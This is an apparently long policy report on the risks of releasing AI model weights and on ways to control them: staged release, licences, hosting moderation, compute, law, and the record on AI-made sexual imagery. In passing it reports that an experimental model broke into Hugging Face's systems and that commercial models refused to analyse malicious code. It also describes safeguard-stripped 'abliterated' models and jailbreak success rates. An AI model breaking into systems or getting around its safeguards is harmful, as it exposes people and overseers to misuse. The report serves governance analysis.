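Tse and colleagues say Z.ai published the weights only once the evaluations and preparations were complete. But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay before the testing was over, so the delay looks more like a schedule than a condition for release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

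### How ability spreads when one developer holds back

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere, and the simplest alternative is a model released by a rival. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, no American company could keep that level of reasoning ability from the public by withholding its own model.

Weights can also leak or be stolen. Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon spread outside that group. Kapoor and colleagues cite the case as evidence that restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. A staged release runs the same risk if it gives many partners the weights, but mostly avoids it if the model stays on the developer's servers.

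Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. This doesn't require access to the original model's weights. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller models, and DeepSeek released six of these alongside R1. A rival can do something similar by sending a hosted model a very large number of questions. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the host may notice the traffic, but it can't take back answers already given.

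Commey's model compares how fast different groups find a substitute for a restricted model. The baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, about 61% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a comparable model. Most casual attackers, who can't steal or distil a model, would still lack one. Publishing the weights would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, and would help casual attackers most.

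This makes it hard to say in general whether withholding helps. Commey compared four policies, from permanent control to nearly unrestricted release, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in some of them. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of cases where casual misuse did little harm, but in 38% of cases where it did a lot. These percentages depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Still, they suggest that the case for withholding a model depends largely on how much damage unskilled people could do with it.

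A developer's own interests are a poor guide to whether it should release a model's weights. A company that sells hosted access profits from keeping them private, whether or not that protects anyone. If a company wants its model to become a standard, it profits from publishing the weights, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

Some commentators have gone further and suggested that restrictions on American models help foreign open-weight developers. They cite the weekend of 13 June 2026, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. TensorFeed, a small news site, reports that a US federal letter cut off a leading closed model at the same time, though it calls the two events "not strictly connected". That account needs better confirmation, and even if it is accurate, the timing proves little. A sudden restriction may well send customers to open models, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before that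 weekend. The launch also gave subscribers only hosted access. Despite its title, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that the weights were still not available to download a day later.

### How far open models are behind

The lag between the best closed models and comparable open ones gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

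AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and reverse engineering, ranging in difficulty from novice (for someone technically minded) to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

The second kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on the simulated attack.

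There are several reasons not to treat four to seven months as a forecast:

- The longer figure comes from a small number of simulated networks, with no defenders responding to the attack.
- AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- The measurements cover cyber ability only. Biology or persuasion could have quite different lags.
- Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule.

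If the lag held for the April models, comparable open weights would have appeared between August and November 2026. Z.ai's own August tests of GLM-5.3 at least show that the gap varies by skill, since the model scored above two leading closed models at finding known flaws and below them at exploiting flaws.

The time an attacker has to wait also differs from the lag between release dates. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it. But running costs can fall quickly. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

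### What a delay is worth

The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain class of software flaw, and defenders with access to it start repairing the affected systems at once. If they fix half of the remaining systems every two months, the share still vulnerable after *t* months is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/2}$$

This gives 25% after four months and about 9% after seven. The two-month figure is an assumption. Commey lists the time from getting a model to having working protection in place among the quantities nobody has measured, so the table includes a faster and a slower rate.

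| Length of delay | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every two months | Half fixed every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 73% still vulnerable | 85% | 95% |
| 4 months | 6% | 25% | 63% |
| 7 months | 1% | 9% | 45% |
| 10 months | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

The repair rate matters at least as much as the length of the delay. Four months with fast repairs leaves far fewer systems exposed than ten months with slow ones. At the middle rate, shortening the delay from six months to four doubles the share of systems still vulnerable, from 12.5% to 25%. A two-week delay like Z.ai's leaves most systems unrepaired at any of these rates, but it may be long enough to fix a few widely used programs or to find a serious fault in the model's safeguards.

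The calculation is probably too optimistic about the later months, because it assumes that repairs continue at the same pace, while some systems have no one looking after them. If nobody ever repairs 10% of the systems and the rest follow the middle rate, about 33% remain vulnerable after four months and 18% after seven. No realistic delay would protect that 10%. Those systems need replacement, or protection that doesn't depend on their owners.

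A delay can also end early if attackers find a substitute. Commey gives the probability that a typical defender with early access has protection in place before this happens and before the weights become public:

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is the delay in years, μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, and λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders take just under five months on average and attackers take just over a year. The probability is then about 9% for a two-week delay and 60% for a six-month delay. It never exceeds 72%, however long the developer waits, because some attackers find a substitute first.

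For this reason, Commey recommends tying the end of the delay to defenders' progress rather than a date. That progress could include testing patches and covering the most widely used open-source software. A developer that does this also needs to decide in advance what would make it reconsider. If a rival publishes a comparable model during the delay, withholding the model protects much less, and the priority becomes getting repairs to the defenders who never had early access.

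## Restricting distribution: licences, hosting platforms and computing

After a developer publishes a model's weights, most people get the model from a hosting site, under a licence, and run it on a machine they own or rent. The developer, the site and the cloud company can each set conditions, and governments can add legal duties. These controls don't stop a capable person who already has a copy, so their value depends on how many other people they stop.

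### How licence terms fade

Meta's Llama licences and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of standard texts, forbid certain harmful uses. Anyone who fine-tunes a model under such a licence and shares the result is generally supposed to pass the restrictions on. The restrictions appear on the new model's page only if someone adds them, but the original model's abilities carry over with the weights either way.

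Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often the restrictions carry over to derived models. They collected public information on 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about 1.03 million links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models with use restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations. They used a program to detect restrictions in the licence texts. In a check on 200 licences, it found 91% of the restrictive ones, and 96% of those it flagged were restrictive.

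The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 generations. After *h* generations, the fitted share is

$$2^{-h/1.31}$$

This gives 59% after one generation, 20% after three and 7% after five.

Many of the new pages give no licence. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of descendants whose licence terms an outsider could work out from public information. It fell from 38% after one generation to 9% after seven. Licences on Python software packages also weakened over the first two steps but then levelled off, probably because packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form.

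Xu and colleagues simulated what a hosting site could do about this. They set the limit at the generation where fewer than a fifth of models could still be checked, which is currently the seventh. Automatically copying a parent's terms to its descendants made no difference when the site did so for fewer than half of the unlabelled models. Many model families have no ancestor with a stated licence, so there is nothing to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. With 75% enforcement, the limit moved to about the twentieth generation on average, though results ranged from the eighth to beyond the thirtieth.

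The restrictions are also lost when models become part of other software. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 87,639 chains from a dataset to a model to an application, in which every item had a known licence. In 37.5% of the chains, at least one category of licence disappeared. Licences written specifically for AI carried over from model to application only 4.2% of the time.

Xu and colleagues point out that a missing licence label doesn't cancel a legal obligation. Criminals will ignore the label anyway, so its absence matters more to honest companies, which can't tell what they agreed to, and to hosting sites looking for grounds to remove a model.

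### Who could enforce a licence

Developers have rarely tried to enforce their terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of some account suspensions but no case in which a developer had sought damages or a court order. They think developers have good reason to hesitate. A licence usually depends on copyright, which requires a human author, and weights are the output of a training program, so copyright may not cover them. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets a copy from a third party may not have.

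Many models have no restrictions on use to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, leaves no room for them. Where restrictions exist, they may not deter a government. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

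Hosting sites can enforce a model's licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a singing model based on Xi Jinping after staff decided that its political use broke the custom licence of one of its components. Staff could decide this because they knew which component was involved and what its licence said. They often wouldn't know this about a model built several generations after the original component.

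### Identifying a model from its weights

A hosting site could check where a model came from instead of relying on the uploader's word. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a derived model still resembles its parent. A fingerprint measures this resemblance, either in the weights or in the model's answers to chosen prompts. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses fingerprints to fill in missing information about models. Xu and colleagues suggest signatures embedded in the weights, or a registry in which the hosting site records each model's ancestry, but say such tools are at an early stage.

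Fingerprints could help a site find renamed copies of a model it has already removed. They are less likely to work on a model distilled from the removed model's answers, because its weights may have nothing in common with the original's. They also work only on files that people upload to a site that checks fingerprints.

### Altered models on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that their safeguards have been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with these things when asked, but that doesn't show that its maker designed it to do so.

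In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released in August. A user called Audnai had uploaded it with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Audnai claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A version from a different user, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still available, and its makers said they had tested it on generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one version and left the others.

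The name seems to have made the difference, since the removed model and Audnai's remaining one could probably do much the same things. A rule that depends on how a model is advertised is easy to get around, because the uploader only has to choose a duller name. The code-hosting site GitHub bans direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm in its *Acceptable Use Policies*, but allows material that also has a legitimate use. That rule is clearer, but it would leave almost every altered model online until someone linked it to an attack.

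### Whether removing models reduces misuse

The argument for removing altered models is that it would hinder casual users. Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made copies to everyone is a different matter. Download patterns give the argument some support. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, while roughly half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. If altered models follow the same pattern, removing a few popular ones would affect many of the people who use them.

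But those people have other options. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The start-up Abliteration AI makes money from models with their refusals removed, as heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) reports.

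The unaltered model may also be almost as useful to an attacker as an altered copy. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's tests of the previous version also found weak safeguards. Removing altered copies of such a model makes misuse less convenient, but attackers can still download the original.

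Removing unrestricted models also hinders defenders. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward accepts that security professionals use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

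Removing altered copies is probably most useful when the model is very large and the original has strong refusals, because the altered copy then offers something the original doesn't and is expensive to host elsewhere. A thousand downloads of a 217 GB file amount to 217 terabytes of traffic. File-sharing networks can spread that load among their users, but casual users are less likely to look there.

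### Why large models need large computers

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in fast memory. The memory needed for the weights alone is

$$\text{gigabytes} = \frac{\text{billions of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, commonly four, usually with some loss of quality.

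| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

A good laptop can therefore hold a compressed model with 8 billion weights. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick, which is more than almost any home computer has. But the programmer Simon Willison noted in January 2026 that people had run earlier Kimi K2 models, with a trillion weights, on a pair of desktop computers costing $10,000 each. That price deters the merely curious, but an organised criminal group could easily pay it.

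Two desktops running a very large model can serve only a few users at a time, so hardware limits the scale of misuse more than it limits access. A gang that wants to run thousands of conversations at once with such a model needs servers, but a small model writes well enough for many frauds.

The computing barrier also gets lower over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Smaller models are also improving, so a criminal who can't run this year's largest model may later be able to run a smaller one that is equally capable.

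### What cloud companies can check

People who don't own the hardware can rent it. A company that only rents out machines usually doesn't see its customers' requests to the model, unlike one that runs the model as a service. But it knows who is paying, how many chips they use and whether anyone has complained about traffic from their account.

These records could reveal a customer using a stolen card, a company under sanctions, or a new customer who wants dozens of specialised chips and can't explain why. They would also help the police after an attack, but are much less likely to reveal one beforehand. At the prices AISI used, one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so a check triggered only by high spending would miss it.

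The newest US rule on cloud customers is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips that they can't legally buy. It doesn't target someone who rents one machine to run a finished model. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule.

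Enforcement is slow even for large shipments. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The criminal inquiry was still going on when the new rule came out.

### Locks in the hardware

Gomes argues that governments should let weights circulate and put the controls in the chips that run them. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), relies on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of what software it is running. A chip could then limit how much computing it does for software without a valid statement, which might make it harder to fine-tune a large model in secret.

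Encrypting the weights applies the same idea. The developer distributes the weights scrambled and gives the key only to a chip that has shown it is running approved software. The chip unscrambles them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Users could run the model on their own premises but could not copy the readable weights or remove the safeguards.

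The components are at different stages. Cloud companies already sell computing in sealed environments, mainly to protect customers' data. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and Gomes lists older chips, large-scale attestation and civil liberties among the remaining problems. A chip's owner can also take it apart, so a lock is much harder to design for a home computer than for a guarded data centre.

Even perfect encryption would not restrict models that are already public, because their weights are readable and run on chips that people already own. A model released only in encrypted form would not really be open-weight, since researchers could not examine the weights and users could change the model only in ways the developer allowed. Encrypted release is a possible stage between a hosted service and full release.

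### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the original developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk, which brings the heaviest obligations. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant. Even the long fine-tuning attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

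The EU's voluntary code of practice accepts that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages them to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes deployers of modified models liable for harm. This gives businesses a reason to be careful, but it has little effect on anonymous uploaders.

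China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues (July 2025) found that the measures dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models. Tse and colleagues report that the national standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities set clearer rules on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations. These recommendations are only advisory, but they could shape what Chinese hosting sites expect.

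US policy is less clear. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, and a federal framework for AI models followed. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). An American developer planning an open release therefore couldn't tell from public documents whether the framework applied. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on its trade blacklist by October, although it was restricting what public bodies could buy.

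The government can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Khawam's account confirms the federal letter that TensorFeed linked to the weekend of GLM-5.2's launch. A similar order could not disable downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

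### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried before to control software that people could easily copy. Until late 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export mass-market products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 university computers to find the right one in three and a half hours.

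Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also printed the program's code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. In January 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls on retail products and published code.

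The export rules had more effect on companies than on individuals. Netscape, for example, offered foreign customers a browser with weaker encryption. People abroad who cared about strong encryption could still find it, but ordinary users got whatever came with the product. Some of the weakness outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit.

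Hardware control did badly too. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Few people bought the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to use its encryption while blocking investigators' access.

Open-weight models resemble encryption in that copies cross borders easily and foreign developers offer their own. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point to Hall. He doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

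The comparison with encryption is much weaker before a model's weights are released. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. This leaves few developers to regulate and makes it more realistic to delay a new capability. Encryption also ran on ordinary computers, so the government had nothing to regulate like the data centres that the largest models still need.

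Failed controls on encryption and on AI models also differ in the harm they cause. Encryption mainly protects its users, so the spread of PGP made many people safer, even though it hindered investigators. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

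## Law, payments and removal: the record on sexual images

Sexual images made without consent are the longest-running large-scale misuse of open-weight models. Some show adults, and others are child sexual abuse material, the usual professional term for sexual images of children. For someone who makes such images on a home computer, the remaining barriers are mostly social, and several have been in place long enough for there to be some evidence of their effects.

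### Who supplies what to whom

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its account in December 2017, when Reddit users made fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping model. Reddit banned their forum two months later, and many of its 90,000 subscribers moved to a dedicated site, MrDeepFakes. The early software took skill to use and gave uneven results.

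Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, made this much easier. It generates realistic images from written descriptions and runs on a home computer. The company published it for ordinary uses, but hobbyists soon began to fine-tune it. Most of them make LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are small files of extra weights that teach a model one subject, such as a particular person's face. They upload these to model-sharing sites, mainly Civitai, for others to download.

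Many people who want a fake nude never run a model themselves. They upload a photograph to a nudification site or app, which runs a model on its own servers and returns a picture of the person apparently naked. The first few pictures are often free. Others request images on forums. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes users of the forum 4chan who make such images on request and help newcomers become providers. These providers mainly use two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Wan.

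People misuse closed models too. In December 2025, X users got its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Unlike Stability AI, X could restrict the feature for all its users, and it began doing so in January.

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common AI tools for producing child abuse material. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, offenders prefer open models because they can work offline, where moderation and detection are unlikely (cited in Casper's 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*).

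### Counting models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a realistic model of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a separate survey of 221,304 Civitai files, found almost the same number, 33,804.

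Hawkins and colleagues also sorted 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. About 2,080 copied the likeness of an identifiable person, and 96% of those copied a woman's. Some of the people whose likenesses were copied in the Civitai models were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

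These figures count models and downloads, not sexual images, and one download can lead to no images or to thousands. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason to avoid such tags. The data also leave out models that people share privately.

### What the IWF has found

The IWF publishes figures on the AI-made child abuse material that its analysts confirm.

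| Period | Still images | Videos | Reports containing AI material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
| January–June 2026 | 6,310 | – | – |

According to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Almost everything it found in 2024 was a still image, so still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands. The Japan Times reports two videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. Of the AI-generated videos, 65% were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the IWF saw.

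The fall in still images did not last. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The number of reports also rose, from 193 to 491 a year (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026).

The IWF is therefore finding more AI material, but its counts are a poor measure of how much people make. They depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and one offender can post a large set of images of the same child. Nobody counts the images that offenders make and keep at home. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that analysts used to recognise AI images partly by their polished look, but that this stopped working in 2025 as styles became more varied. Some AI images now probably pass as photographs.

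AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. That is a reason not to let work on AI images displace other work against child abuse. But the share is a poor measure of the harm, because offenders often train models on images of real victims and then make new images of them.

### Criminal offences and deterrence

British law treats a realistic AI image of child abuse the same as a photograph. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) reports that the law also bans adapting a model to make such images or sharing a model adapted for this, and that building one can bring up to five years in prison. A British law of 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it.

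Other countries have more gaps. The IWF notes that AI-made child abuse images are not illegal in every EU country, though a proposed directive would change that. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that several punish the "creator" of an image without making clear whether that means the person who typed the request, the person who fine-tuned the model or the company that runs the app.

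Offences that cover tools let prosecutors charge someone who builds abuse models for other people but never shares an image. They also give the police something to look for on a seized computer. These offences can't cover the general models that abuse models are built on, which millions of people use lawfully.

It is hard to tell whether any of these laws deters people. Britain's National Crime Agency told the IWF that police arrest nearly 1,000 people and safeguard over 1,200 children a month in connection with online child sexual abuse. These figures cover every kind of online abuse and, as with fraud, they don't measure deterrence. The IWF's numbers kept rising as the new laws came in, though they might have risen faster without the laws.

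Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. That chance is low for someone who works offline and shares nothing. It is much higher for a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it round the school, which is a common form of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A clear law that schools explain to pupils may well prevent some of these cases, because many of those involved are not determined offenders.

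### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai depends on card payments, so payment companies have leverage over it that they don't have over its users. On 23 April 2025 it tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from these companies. In May it banned all models of real people, but its card processor still stopped serving it that month.

The ban removed the largest public collection of such models. Users re-uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted.

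In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sharing sites for image models openly advertised for something the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by May 2026. The day after Civitai's April change, many of them appeared on CivArchive, which has no published content rules and links to files stored elsewhere. Nearly 2,900 of the models, or 12%, were still available there after their original sites banned them.

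Most of the 23,947 models have nothing to do with real victims. Three-quarters produce sexual content, much of it lawful in many countries, and many copy copyrighted characters. Wang and colleagues labelled 935 as models of real people and 1,105 as showing minors in sexual contexts. Civitai had 34,439 models of real people at the end of 2024, which suggests that openly advertised ones have become much scarcer. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and uploaders disguise the keywords to avoid moderators.

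Most likely, the public supply of these models shrank and part of it moved somewhere less convenient. This probably deters some casual users who don't already have a copy.

Payment companies have much less influence over the people who make the models. On Civitai, tips for all the celebrity models together came to roughly $1,500, so most uploaders were not motivated by money. Wang and colleagues found an exception, an operation that used 668 models to advertise a custom-model service and completed 914 orders. Relying on payment companies also risks pushing out lawful sexual content along with the abuse, and a site that loses its processor has little chance to appeal.

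### Nudification sites and the people who pay for them

A business that sells fake nudes is easier to obstruct than a person running a model at home, because it depends more on other companies. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find or sell these images. The table below compares the main ones for a commercial site and a private user.

| What a nudification site needs | Who can withhold it | Does a private user need it? |
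|---|---|---|
| An image model | Developers and hosting sites, before the download | Once |
| Card payments | Card companies and processors | No |
| Advertising | Social networks and advertising companies | No |
| Web hosting, security and sign-in | Companies such as Cloudflare and Google | No |
| A place where customers find it | Search engines and app stores | Only to find the model |
| Photographs of the victim | Almost nobody, once they are public | Yes |

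Losing one service provider can close a site permanently. MrDeepFakes had run for about seven years when it shut down in May 2025, after a company it relied on ended its service.

Lawsuits have had partial success. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, and in 2025 the office reported that ten were offline or no longer reachable from California, though sites that block Californians may still serve users elsewhere. Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind one group of nudification apps in 2025 over its advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Such suits work best against operators with a known address and money to lose, but many operators hide both.

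The European Union has gone further and banned the systems themselves. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell or offer an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

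General image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model such as Stable Diffusion, for example by removing its safeguards, counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. This protects the original developer from responsibility for every later misuse, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked. The liable person may therefore be an anonymous hobbyist. The AI Act mostly does not cover purely personal use, so making images at home remains a matter for criminal law.

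*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the first day of the EU ban. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The one site that was no longer accessible operated under Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

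Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic photograph of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid harming anyone. No site rejected the photograph because of its content, and six returned a nude image for free. The main precaution was a box where users confirm they have consent. The test doesn't quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects identifiable people. To prove that, regulators would need to see how the sites process photographs, or test them with real photographs donated by volunteers.

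At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If those two sites were closed, another operator could still use the model, but would have to find hosting, customers and a way to take payments.

One day is too short to judge a ban, and enforcement, most of which falls to national authorities, is only starting. Germany's authority has more than 40 new posts for its work on AI, while Austria's Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority (Grüne, 2026). EU traffic to the same ten sites in mid-2027 would be a reasonable first measure of the ban's effect, as long as someone also counts the sites that replace them.

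### Taking images down

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms had until May 2026 to comply. Britain has adopted a 48-hour limit too, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. A deadline shortens how long an image stays up, but only on platforms that obey the law and only after the victim has found it.

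Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Targeted and Ignored* how much can remain after a removal. They searched 200 websites that host deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images on a live page. For 22 members, a page showed a link to a nudification app beside their biography or portrait. For 26, Google still listed results from websites that were already offline, so a search for the person's name could still bring up a pornographic title.

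Shultz and colleagues therefore want search engines to drop all results from websites that the authorities have seized. This would take little effort and help people whose names are searched often, such as politicians and job applicants.

App stores matter more for people who are looking for a tool. The European Commission says they are often the main way users get nudification apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens of these apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, and each company removed some after hearing about it. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep such apps from spreading.

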